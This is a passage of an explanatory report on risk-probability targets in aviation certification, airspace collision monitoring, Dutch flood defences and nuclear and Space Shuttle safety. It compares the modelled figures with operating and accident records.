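With an inspection every 100 hours, the aircraft misses the target even with the FAA's allowance of a factor of three. The equipment is identical in all four rows, so whether the aircraft meets the target depends on how often mechanics inspect the backup. If an airline inspected it every 100 hours when the manufacturer had assumed every 10, the probability of losing both channels would be ten times the certified figure, and the pilots would notice no difference.

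The calculation also assumes that the two channels fail independently. If 5% of the active channel's failures also disabled the backup, as with the reactor's diesel generators, the aircraft would lose both at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 500 times the ceiling. With inspections every 10 hours, the design stays below 10⁻⁹ only if no more than about one in 20,000 of the active channel's failures also disables the backup. Nobody could measure such a small fraction in advance, because at 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, 20,000 failures would take two billion hours of operation. The engineers' search for shared causes may well find all the important ones, but their confidence that it has rests on their judgement of the design rather than on failure statistics.

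### What the FAA changed in 2024

Until 2024, American rules allowed the FAA to certify an aircraft in which a hidden failure combined with one other failure could cause a catastrophe. The rules also did not require inspections for such hidden failures, although manufacturers commonly specified them. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), an FAA final rule that took effect that September, attributes some past accidents and incidents partly to weak design standards for hidden failures.

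Manufacturers must now eliminate hidden failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, as far as is practical. Where they cannot, they must minimise the time for which the failure can go unnoticed. Stricter requirements apply to pairs like the one in the example, where two failures cause a catastrophe and one can stay hidden for more than one flight:

- The manufacturer must show that it is impractical to make the design tolerate a further fault.
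- Once the hidden failure has happened, the probability of the remaining failure must be no higher than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.
- The probability that the hidden failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000.

The pair as a whole must still meet the 10⁻⁹ ceiling, but it can do so and still break the new limits. In one example from the circular, the active part fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the hidden part fails at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and is checked every 1,000 hours. Just before a check, the probability of losing both is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is below the ceiling. But the probability that the hidden part has already failed is 4 in 1,000, which is too high under the new rule. The FAA does not want many aircraft flying one failure away from disaster, even if that last failure is very unlikely.

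A design can also meet the new limits and still exceed the ceiling. In the example, inspecting the backup every 100 hours keeps the probability of a hidden failure at or below 1 in 1,000, and the active channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the pair still fails more often than the ceiling allows.

The final rule also requires manufacturers to list, in the aircraft's airworthiness limitations, the maintenance tasks needed to prevent these failure conditions. This gives the assumed inspection interval some legal force, but it doesn't guarantee that mechanics will carry out each inspection correctly.

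The FAA first proposed a limit of 1 in 1,000 for every significant hidden failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even where three, four or five failures had to coincide before anything serious happened. The agency moved the general limit into the circular as one acceptable approach and kept it in the regulation only for pairs of failures. This brought the American rule closer to the European one, which EASA had updated in 2020. One of the few remaining differences is that the FAA exempts a manufacturer from the general duty to eliminate or minimise a hidden failure if the design would meet its probability ceiling even with that failure already present.

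### The disputed formula in the circular

Appendix F of the circular is meant to tell engineers how to calculate the average probability per flight hour. According to MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, nobody can follow it. MathPages is an unsigned personal website, though its author says he helped write the latest edition of ARP4761, the industry's main guide to these calculations. He complains that the FAA rewrote the appendix after public comment had closed and made its formula for hidden failures meaningless.

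The correct method is to calculate the probability that the failure is present on each flight, add up these probabilities and divide by the number of flights. The circular's formula for hidden failures instead divides the probability for a single, unspecified flight by the number of flights, so the complaint about the formula is correct.

The formula is still wrong if it refers to the last flight before an inspection, because it gives the same result however often the backup is inspected. In the example, flights last two hours and the backup is inspected every 100 hours, or 50 flights. The probability that the backup has failed rises to about 10⁻³ by the fiftieth flight and averages about 5 × 10⁻⁴ over all 50 flights. Dividing the last flight's probability by 50, as the formula does, gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is the probability that a working backup breaks during any one flight. With an inspection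 every 10 hours, the formula still gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, even though the backup would spend only a tenth as much time broken.

MathPages overstates the problem when it argues that manufacturers cannot use the circular to show compliance at all, because the FAA also describes the correct method in words in the same part of the appendix. An engineer who follows that description will get about 5 × 10⁻⁹ for the example with inspections every 100 hours. Manufacturers can also ask to use the older formula, which, according to MathPages, is still in Europe's guidance. But a manufacturer should agree on the method with the FAA before relying on a result for a hidden failure, because two engineers who read the same appendix could get very different numbers.

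### What the number leaves out

Engineers do not calculate a probability for mistakes in the design or software. They can estimate from records how quickly a generator wears out, but a programming error is present from the start and causes problems whenever certain inputs occur. The FAA accepts that complex systems have too many possible states to test them all, so it relies on "development assurance", in which the manufacturer follows a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors, with more work required where an error could do more harm.

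Two industry standards describe most of this process. ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, including checks that the requirements are complete and correct. DO-178C sorts software into five levels. Software whose failure could be catastrophic is normally Level A, where developers must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 at Level D. For example, Level A testers must show that each condition in a logical decision can change the outcome on its own.

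Following the strictest process does not show that software fails less than once in a billion hours. RTCA's standard DO-178C warns that a software level does not imply a failure rate. The probability calculation therefore leaves out software failures, as if the software always worked correctly. If both channels in the example ran the same program, one error could disable both, and the figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would not include that possibility. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that using a different program in each channel would help only partly.

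The calculation also leaves out human error. Reactor analysts estimate how often operators make mistakes, but the FAA does not consider this feasible for pilots or mechanics. Specialists instead judge, sometimes using simulator tests, whether the crew would recognise a problem and have time to deal with it. If they are satisfied, the analysis can assume the crew responds successfully.

This assumption can greatly affect the calculated risk. Suppose a failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and is catastrophic unless the pilots respond correctly. If the analysis assumes they always do, the failure adds nothing to the calculated probability of a catastrophe. If they actually respond incorrectly once in a thousand times, it adds 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the ceiling. The crews in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019 did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

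Other causes fall outside section 25.1309. The FAA has separate requirements for the strength of the wings and fuselage and for engine parts that burst through their casing. It also excludes sabotage from the section.

Saying that an aircraft "meets 10⁻⁹" therefore means that, for each catastrophic condition they identified and analysed numerically, engineers calculated that random equipment failures would cause it no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The aircraft may crash more often than that, because the calculation covers only those failures and assumes that the software works, the crew responds correctly and mechanics carry out inspections on time.

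The FAA notes in the circular that the ceilings are not its goals or expectations for accident rates. It also warns that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. According to an opinion article in Vertical, an aviation magazine, the industry also has no systematic process for checking that the assumptions behind a safety assessment stay valid throughout an aircraft type's life.

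### Does the calculation make aircraft safe?

John Downer, a sociologist who studies technological risk, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that calculations like these cannot explain why airliners are so safe. He points out that engineers cannot demonstrate such safety by testing alone, so they have to judge whether their tests are realistic and which failures are independent. In his view, nobody can verify those judgements to the accuracy that a figure of 10⁻⁹ requires.

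Downer attributes the safety of airliners mainly to slow design change and long experience in service. Most of a new airliner closely resembles aircraft that have already flown for millions of hours. When an airliner crashes, investigators look for the cause, and engineers correct it in the rest of the fleet and in later designs. According to Downer, manufacturers can predict a new airliner's reliability because they know how similar ones have performed, and the formal calculation gets credit for knowledge that came from accidents. He doubts that industries without this experience, such as nuclear power, can reach the same reliability by adopting similar assessment methods.

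Engineers can reply that they never relied on the number alone. The FAA tells manufacturers that calculations should supplement engineering judgement and fail-safe design, in which engineers assume that parts will break. It has kept the same ceilings since Concorde because, in its view, experience in service shows that this combination of methods gives acceptable safety. Engineers can also point out that the analysis changes what they build. In the worked example, they learn from it, without waiting for an accident, that they should inspect the backup every 10 hours instead of every 100.

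History gives them some further support. According to the article in Vertical, automatic landing systems in the 1960s had too many interconnections for the older, prescriptive rules, so regulators set probability targets instead and left designers to show that they had met them. The method later spread to Concorde and then to other large aircraft. If this account is right, the calculations helped the industry introduce equipment that had little service experience.

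The accident record cannot settle this disagreement, because airliners have had cautious design, accident investigation and probability calculations all at the same time. The service record the FAA cites is evidence that the whole approach works, but not that 10⁻⁹ is an accurate estimate for any particular failure. The FAA also concedes part of Downer's case by using that record to defend the calculation. His argument is much less persuasive as a reason to stop calculating, because a fault tree can reveal a dangerous shared part or an inspection interval that is too long, even if its final figure is wrong.

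Very new aircraft designs would be a better test. EASA applies the 10⁻⁹ ceiling to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over built-up areas, although these aircraft have no decades-long record of airline service. The FAA asks for extra caution in analyzing or designing new systems when manufacturers lack the data to validate their assumptions. If Downer is right, a calculated 10⁻⁹ deserves less confidence for one of these aircraft than for a modest update of an established airliner.

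## Which modelled targets are re-checked during operation?

Airspace monitors recalculate the risk of mid-air collision every year, and Dutch dike managers recalculate the probability of flooding for each section of the country's main defences at least every twelve years. An aircraft manufacturer shows only once, before certification, that a design meets its probability ceilings. A private regulator licensed to deliver an outcome would have to show repeatedly that it was meeting its target, as the airspace monitors and dike managers do.

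### A yearly target for mid-air collisions

Airliners cruising between 29,000 and 41,000 feet once had to stay 2,000 feet above or below one another. As altimeters improved, aviation authorities halved the distance to 1,000 feet, a standard called the reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM). This made room for more flights but left less margin for error.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, therefore uses a target level of safety for this airspace. The risk of collision from loss of vertical separation should not exceed 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour. Technical causes, such as altimeter errors, may account for at most half of this, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. Mistakes by pilots and controllers have no separate limit, but they count towards the total.

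As with reactors, accidents are too rare to show whether a region meets the target, so regional monitoring agencies, which ICAO's regional planning bodies approve, calculate the risk instead. Even if the risk were five times the target, the Pacific airspace that one American agency monitors would have about a 60% chance of going ten years without a fatal collision.

### The collision model, factor by factor

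The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency (AAMA) explains the calculation in a training presentation, AAMA's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026). The model treats each aircraft as a rectangular box. Two aircraft collide if their boxes overlap lengthwise, sideways and vertically at the same moment. For aircraft flying in the same direction on parallel tracks, the expected number of collisions per hour is:

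N = E × (λx / d) × Py × Pz × (ẋ/2λx + ẏ/2λy + ż/2λz)

- **E** is occupancy, a measure of how many other aircraft are close by. Analysts count neighbours within a distance d, such as 120 nautical miles. In AAMA's example, aircraft follow each other 120 miles apart on two tracks, which gives an occupancy of 2.
- **λx / d** scales this count down to the length of an aircraft, λx. For an aircraft 0.026 nautical miles long and a counting distance of 120 miles, it is about 1 in 4,600.
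- **Py** is the probability that the two aircraft overlap sideways. More precise navigation can raise it, because aircraft on the same route stay closer to its centreline.
- **Pz** is the probability that they overlap vertically.
- **The bracket** divides relative speeds in each direction (ẋ, ẏ and ż) by the aircraft's dimensions. It represents how often aircraft move into overlap.

With the aircraft sizes for traffic between the American mainland and Hawaii, the bracket is about 40 times larger for aircraft meeting head-on than for aircraft flying the same way. In the 2024 inputs from the American agency, the Pacific Approvals Registry and Monitoring Organization (PARMO, 2025), aircraft flying the same way differ in speed by 13 knots on average. Each flies at about 480 knots, so two aircraft meeting head-on close at about 960 knots.

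Vertical overlap matters even more. PARMO puts its probability at 4.68 × 10⁻⁹ for two aircraft correctly separated by 1,000 feet, and at 0.42 for two at the same level. The second figure is about 90 million times the first, so, all else being equal, one minute at another aircraft's level adds as much risk as 170 years of correctly separated flight.

Analysts therefore calculate the risk from mistakes separately. They add up the minutes that aircraft spent at the wrong level and count the levels that aircraft crossed without clearance. They then multiply each total by the modelled risk per minute or per crossing.

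### Who supplies the inputs?

Monitoring agencies check altimeters independently of airlines, by comparing an aircraft's height with readings from ground equipment or with the position data it broadcasts. ICAO advises national authorities to ensure that aircraft undergo this monitoring every two years or 1,000 flight hours. Between 2016 and 2026, PARMO and its North American counterpart found 278 aircraft with large altimeter errors, according to ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting* (2026), the record of a regional safety group. The agencies also estimate traffic density, usually from a one-month sample of flights that air traffic centres send them.

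The agencies depend on reports to learn about mistakes. Controllers are supposed to report every large height deviation, which is an unexpected departure of 300 feet or more from an aircraft's level. A scrutiny group then decides how long the aircraft was unprotected. In PARMO's 2024 assessment, experts from the Oakland control centre judged that duration for errors in handovers from Honolulu to their own centre. The organisation whose performance is under review therefore helps determine the input that most affects the result.

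The 2025 estimates below are in units of 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, so the target is 5. The Middle East row comes from the *RVSM Safety Monitoring Report (SMR) 2025* (2026) by the Middle East Regional Monitoring Agency (MIDRMA). The other rows come from ICAO.

| Airspace | Technical risk | Total risk | Height deviations reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific (PARMO) | 0.09 | 8.05 | 74 |
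| Japan | 0.35 | 3.21 | 59 |
| Australia and some Pacific neighbours | 0.10 | 2.2 | 123 |
| South-East Asia | 1.36 | 1.82 | 63 |
| Middle East | 0.09 | 0.93 | 3 used in the calculation |
| China | 0.13 | 0.92 | 251 |

The Middle East's total is less than a fifth of the target, and MIDRMA recorded the safety objective as achieved, but it also warns against relying on the total. The three deviations in the calculation lasted 95 seconds altogether, whereas PARMO counted 880 minutes at incorrect levels in the Pacific in 2024. MIDRMA left out hundreds of other reports, which concerned faulty handovers between control centres. Some of these may have carried no risk, since controllers often notice such errors before the aircraft arrives. But MIDRMA received no reports in several categories of pilot and controller error, which it attributes to "under-reporting rather than an absence of operational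 deviations".

Reporting varies widely elsewhere too. Indonesia had one report of an error in height or horizontal position per 4,349 flying hours in 2025, while South-East Asia, which ICAO lists separately, had one per 46,259. Controllers in South-East Asia may make fewer mistakes, report fewer of them, or both. The agency responsible for much of Asia raised the possibility of under-reporting after several centres, including Delhi and Hanoi, had repeatedly reported months with no deviations. The model does not correct for missing reports, so a region can appear to become more dangerous when its reporting becomes more complete.

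Some arrangements make it harder for a centre to leave out its own errors. A computer script now reports every handover error between Honolulu and Oakland, so nobody has to report them voluntarily. China and South Korea share reports directly, and each side checks the other's. In 2025, Shanghai's controllers confirmed 29 of the 37 deviations that Incheon's controllers had reported in RVSM airspace. Neither arrangement would catch a deviation that both people and computers missed.

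### What happened when the Pacific missed the target

PARMO's estimate for the Pacific was 18.6 × 10⁻⁹ in 2023 and rose to 25.4 × 10⁻⁹ in 2024, when it was about five times the target. Altimeters contributed almost nothing. More than half of the 2024 estimate came from handovers between Honolulu and Oakland. Honolulu's computer system cannot update a flight's expected path and send the change to Oakland. If an aircraft arrives earlier than Oakland's system expects, controllers may be keeping other aircraft out of the wrong part of the sky.

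One other incident contributed 6.5 × 10⁻⁹, more than the entire target. A flight plan had expired in the computer system and the neighbouring centre did not hand the aircraft over properly, so controllers left its level unprotected for 100 minutes. Engineers then changed the software to keep flight plans for longer.

The handover problem has lasted much longer. Estimates for traffic between the American mainland and Hawaii exceeded the target every year from 2018 to 2025, according to PARMO's *2025 Central East Pacific Traffic Flow Assessment (Hot Spot N)* (2026). The regional safety group's recorded response for each of the first seven years was "Continue Monitoring".

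After a task force investigated in 2021, Honolulu's controllers began calculating arrival times by hand and Oakland's received extra training. Oakland also acquired a tool that warns of possible conflicts when the information from Honolulu is wrong. But the FAA had delayed replacing Honolulu's computer system for years in favour of other priorities, and the replacement is not due until 2027.

The estimate for the Hawaii traffic fell from 15.1 × 10⁻⁹ in 2024 to 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ in 2025. PARMO attributes the fall to the corrective action, but it also changed how it measures the length of an error. If a controller asks an aircraft for its position before correcting its details in the computer, PARMO may now treat the error as ending at the request instead of the correction. This is defensible, since a controller who has asked for the position is probably aware of the aircraft. But PARMO gives no 2025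 estimate using the old method, so it is unclear how much of the fall reflects safer operation.

ICAO's regional group also keeps a list of "hot spots", where the number of deviations or their share of the risk is unusually high. All 13 places on the 2026 list are there because of handover errors, and nine have been listed since 2015. *Elevated Risk of Mid-Air Collision at Airspace Boundaries in RVSM Airspace* (2025), issued by Malaysia's regulator, CAAM, warns about the same type of error. A place normally stays on the list until the countries involved show that they have dealt with the cause, but the listing does not set a deadline for doing so.

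### Flood probabilities for Dutch dikes

Dutch law imposes firmer consequences when a target is missed. Since 2017, it has set a permitted yearly probability of flooding for each section of the main dikes, dunes and dams. As a baseline, nobody living behind them should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. Standards are stricter for sections where a breach could kill many people or cause great economic damage.

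Each dike section has an alert value and a maximum permitted probability. The alert value is between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000 per year for almost all sections, and the maximum is usually about three times higher. When a section crosses the alert value, the dike's manager still has time to plan a reinforcement before the section exceeds the maximum.

The managers, mostly regional water boards, assess the dikes with methods that the national government prescribes. They calculate how often the water will reach different heights and how likely the dike is to fail at each one. Suppose a river reaches a dangerous level once in 100 years and the dike has a 1 in 50 chance of failing when it does. That adds 1 in 5,000 to the dike's yearly probability of failure. A full assessment covers many water levels and several types of failure, including waves washing over the top, a slope collapsing, and seepage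 carrying away sand from under the dike.

The government supplies statistics on water levels and waves, while the water boards survey their own dikes and soil. A national inspectorate reviews the results. In the first round of assessments, which ended in 2022, well over 1,000 of roughly 3,500 kilometres of defences fell short of the new standards. The government wants all the defences to comply by 2050, and a national programme funds most of the reinforcement. A water board therefore has less reason than an airline or a reactor owner to make its risk look low. It may even gain from a pessimistic estimate, because a failing section qualifies for national money.

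Dutch engineers disagree about whether the models overstate the danger. Calculations have given some dike sections such high probabilities of failure that breaches should be fairly common. If 20 sections each had a 1 in 50 chance of failing per year, there would be a failure every two and a half years on average. Yet the main river dikes held during the high water of 1993 and 1995, although the authorities evacuated about 250,000 people in 1995. Critics suspect that the models overestimate the risk from seepage and from soil that nobody has sampled closely.

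Defenders of the models reply that the rivers did not reach the most extreme levels that the dikes must withstand, and that one flood can threaten many sections at once, so long quiet periods are normal even if the risk is high. A dike that survives a high flood still gives both sides useful evidence, because part of its calculated probability of failure reflects doubt about the soil rather than chance, and its survival should reduce that doubt. Engineers can include this "proven strength" in an assessment, but it is weaker evidence about water levels the dike has never faced.

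### What makes repeated checks possible

Both calculations depend on physical relationships that change little between assessments, so when traffic grows or river levels rise, analysts can update the relevant number and keep the rest of the model. If those relationships changed too, analysts could not easily tell whether a new result reflected a change in the risk or in the model.

A prescribed method serves the same purpose, but it still leaves room for judgement. Monitoring agencies all use ICAO's collision model, yet at a meeting in June 2026 they could not agree whether to count flights by aircraft not approved for RVSM airspace as a technical risk or an operational one. PARMO's new way of timing errors also shows that a regulator needs to see results under both the old and new methods whenever the method changes.

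Independent measurement is easiest for physical quantities such as an aircraft's height or a river's level, and harder for human mistakes, which account for most of the Pacific estimate. A regulator can have little confidence in a low estimate unless it also knows how many mistakes go unreported.

A missed target must also lead to action. Dutch law requires a dike that fails its assessment to be reinforced, with funding and a set date, although the work can take decades. In the Pacific, the yearly calculation identified the fault and showed how serious it was, but flights continued for eight years with the risk above the target while controllers waited for a new computer system.

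## Have the modelled figures matched the accident record?

Core damage has occurred at the world's reactors more often than once per 10,000 reactor-years, and NASA lost two Space Shuttles in 135 flights after some of its managers had put the risk at 1 in 100,000 per flight. Airliners seem to have done better than their certification targets require. No single reactor or aircraft has run long enough to test the estimate for it, so these comparisons pool many machines, and the answer depends a good deal on which ones the analyst includes.

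### What a fleet's record can show

Suppose a fleet has run for 4,000 reactor-years and its modelled core damage frequency is 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. If that figure is right, the expected number of core damage events is 0.4, and the chance of at least one is 33%. If the true frequency is ten times higher, the expected number is 4, and the chance of seeing one or none is only 9%. A record of one event or none is therefore some evidence that the modelled figure is not ten times too low. It provides almost no evidence about a twofold error, or about any one plant in the fleet.

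The real fleets are now larger. American reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years. The world total was 15,247 at the end of 2012, according to international data used in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014). A little over 400 reactors have been running since then, which brings the total to about 21,000.

| Fleet | Reactor-years | Expected events at 10⁻⁴ | Chance of at least one | Expected events at 10⁻³ | Chance of one or none |
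|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 4,000 | 0.4 | 33% | 4 | 9% |
| United States | 5,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 5 | 4% |
| World | 21,000 | 2.1 | 88% | 21 | About 1 in 60 million |

The United States has had one core damage accident at a large commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island. That is a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, twice the NRC's benchmark. With only one event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻³, so the American record is consistent with both the benchmark and a rate several times higher.

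### Counting core melts

The worldwide record has more events, but there is no official list of them. Raju counted only accidents that melted a significant amount of fuel at a commercial reactor. His list has eight: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. This gives a rate of 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ accidents per reactor-year, or 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ if the three at Fukushima count as one.

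The fleet has had no further accident of this kind, so these counts can be compared with the 2.1 events expected in 21,000 reactor-years at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The chance of eight or more would be about 1 in 670, but that calculation treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, although one tsunami caused all three. If Fukushima counts as one event, the total is six, and the chance of six or more is about 2%. A count of only the three famous accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, would be consistent with that rate, because three or more would happen 35% of the time. On Raju's definition, the world's reactors as a group have probably not met 10⁻⁴, though they may have missed it by only a factor of three or four.

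Raju tested the accident frequencies, ranging from 10⁻⁷ to 7 × 10⁻⁷, that vendors had claimed for reactors they hoped to build in India. He began with no preference for any frequency, updated on the accident record and calculated the probability that the true frequency was as low as the vendors claimed. When he counted Fukushima as a single accident, the result most favourable to the vendors was 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

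Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, used a broader list of ten core melts in about 14,500 reactor-years, which counts Fukushima once and includes several accidents at experimental and early reactors. Assuming a constant rate, they estimated 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ core melts per reactor-year. A model in which the rate falls steadily over time fitted the data significantly better and gave an estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for 2011. The same ten accidents therefore give a rate of nearly seven times the 10⁻⁴ goal or about a third of it, depending on the model.

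They also tried a model that gives recent years more weight. In that model, Fukushima raised the estimated rate from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to about 2 × 10⁻³. That is a 44-fold increase, but their abstract calls it tenfold, so the size of the jump deserves little trust. The estimate is still sensitive to a single new accident, because giving older years less weight leaves few reactor-years to base it on.

Other analysts have found less improvement. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign of learning from past accidents, depending on the database. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the early reactors. Four of the ten melts on Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's list happened between 1959 and 1967, when few reactors were running, and leaving them out would make any downward trend much shallower.

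Because core melts are so few, some researchers count lesser events too. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 that each killed at least one person or did at least $50,000 of damage. They included accidents at mines and fuel factories and in transport, as well as at power stations. For accidents costing over $20 million, with each death valued at $6 million, they estimated the current rate at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide. The rate fell substantially after Chernobyl and has been roughly flat since.

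| Estimate | What counts as an event | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Raju | Significant fuel melting at a commercial reactor | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ (3.9 × 10⁻⁴ with Fukushima counted once) |
| Rose and Sweeting | Core melt | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, constant rate | Core melt, including experimental reactors | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, falling rate | The same | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in 2011 |
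| Wheatley and colleagues | Any nuclear energy accident costing over $20 million | 2 to 3 × 10⁻³ |

The last row does not test a core damage goal, since most of its events damaged no core. It is more useful as evidence about severity. Moderate accidents became rarer after Three Mile Island, but the largest grew so costly that Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage in the database. A later summary by the same researchers, *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (2016), gave at least even odds of another accident as costly as Chernobyl within 30 to 60 years, with a standard error of about 50%. A goal for the frequency of core damage does not limit losses of this kind, because it counts a melt inside an intact containment the same as one that forces a whole province to evacuate.

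### Is it fair to pool the reactors?

The obvious objection is that there is no average reactor. Chernobyl had a Soviet design with no Western-style containment building, and the Saint-Laurent reactors were gas-cooled, so neither is good evidence about a modern water-cooled reactor in Finland. Plant owners have also changed their equipment and training after each major accident. After Three Mile Island, for example, they introduced full-scale control room simulators and plant-specific PRAs.

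These are strong objections to using 5 × 10⁻⁴ as the risk of any particular reactor today, but they are weaker as a defence of figures near 10⁻⁷. Raju allowed for up to a 50-fold improvement since the first commercial reactors and still found the vendors' claims wildly improbable. However, that result depends heavily on the 50-fold limit. If the rate fell 50-fold and the industry still had eight accidents, the current rate would be about 4 × 10⁻⁵, some 60 times the highest vendor figure. Raju's assumption excludes a vendor's claim that a new design is a thousand times safer than the old ones before any data are considered. He showed that such a claim would need a break with the industry's past, and the new designs have too little operating experience to establish one.

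In *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, Bizet and Lévêque (2016) explained that with 400 reactors in operation, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year means a major accident every 25 years, while a rate of 10⁻⁶ means one every 2,500 years.

Wheatley and colleagues report another answer from PRA specialists. Many PRAs cover only normal operation, or only faults that begin inside the plant, so their totals shouldn't be compared with the record of all accidents worldwide. This is true, and it defends the method, but it also means that these partial totals can't show a regulator that a plant meets a safety goal covering all of its risk.

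### Near misses as a test of PRA

Near misses are far more common than core damage, and the NRC has analysed them since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the programme to the Lewis group, whose review of the Reactor Safety Study urged the agency to make more use of operating data.

When a plant reports a serious fault or an emergency shutdown, analysts enter what happened into a risk model of that plant and calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage. The event generally counts as a precursor if that probability is at least 10⁻⁶, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least 10⁻³.

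When the plant with two diesel generators described earlier loses grid power, the probability of core damage is 0.0023 × 0.1, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. If one generator is already dismantled, only the other has to fail, and the probability rises to 0.03 × 0.1, or 3 × 10⁻³. Losing grid power in that condition would be a significant precursor even if the remaining generator started without trouble.

Analysts can add up these probabilities for a whole fleet and divide by its reactor-years. If the PRA's estimate that such plants lose grid power 0.03 times a year is right, the result for this sequence will be close to the PRA's figure of 6.9 × 10⁻⁶. A much higher result would mean that power cuts, or power cuts while a generator is unavailable, are more frequent than the PRA's figures imply.

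The first results suggested that the early estimates were too low. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core-damage accidents* identified 52 significant events at American plants between 1969 and 1979. The NRC reported that they implied a severe core damage frequency of 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, which is 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. Because the period covered so few reactor-years, the result depended heavily on three events: the Three Mile Island accident, a loss of control room instruments at Rancho Seco in California, and a cable fire. Oak Ridge found a lower frequency for 1980 and 1981, though it could not establish that every part of the decrease was statistically significant.

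NRC staff have described the programme as "a partial check" on the accident scenarios that PRAs predict. It is partial because each calculation draws on experience only up to the near miss and relies on a model for the rest of the path to core damage. If the model's common-cause failure rates are too low, the near miss will look safer than it was. But analysts learn from these events where the models are wrong, and the NRC corrects its own reference models accordingly.

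The recent record is better. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. The agency also reports no new ways for components to fail, and it takes the absence of any rising trend as a sign that owners and inspectors are controlling the risk. That inference is shaky because two losses of grid power account for about 65% of the ten-year total risk, and one more such event could raise that total considerably. Failures of emergency diesel generators have also become more common, with 16 such precursors in three years, equal to the highest number on record.

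### Fukushima Daiichi

Before 2011, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had assessed the risk of core damage at Fukushima Daiichi from faults inside the plant, such as pipe breaks and pump failures. Its estimates were of the order of one in a million per reactor-year or lower. They did not include tsunamis.

TEPCO chose a maximum tsunami height and designed the plant for it. The height was 3.1 metres when the company built the plant in the 1960s, and TEPCO raised it to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. The first four reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. A wave higher than the maximum had no probability attached to it, so nobody could include it in the plant's total accident probability.

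Escobar Rangel and Lévêque note that researchers had documented higher waves, of more than 10 metres, in the area by the 1980s, and they accuse both TEPCO and the Japanese regulator of ignoring this evidence. In 2002 a government panel warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off Japan's east coast. TEPCO's engineers applied that assumption to Fukushima in 2008 and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Managers asked a professional society to study the method further and did not build new defences.

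On 11 March 2011, waves of about 14 metres flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Raju points out that the flood disabled 12 of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators. Three reactors lost cooling and their cores melted. If each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would be about 10⁻¹¹.

As a rough estimate, if a wave high enough to flood the site comes once in 1,000 years and causes core damage half the time, the omitted flood risk adds 5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. That is five times the usual goal and 500 times an estimate of 10⁻⁶ for internal faults. Even if TEPCO's figures for pumps and pipes were all correct, the plant would still have missed the goal. The per-reactor figure also didn't show that one wave could damage several reactors at once, leaving their crews to compete for the same equipment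 and damaged roads.

### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle is a harsher test, because it failed often enough for one programme's flights to show that some of the estimates were wrong. Challenger broke up in January 1986, on the 25th Shuttle flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA would expect to lose one Shuttle in 274 years of daily launches.

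NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, the second being Columbia in 2003. The probability of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39% if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 had been right. The managers' figure did not come from a PRA like those reactor owners perform, and NASA had made little use of such methods before Challenger. The case is therefore stronger evidence against optimistic assertions than against fault trees.

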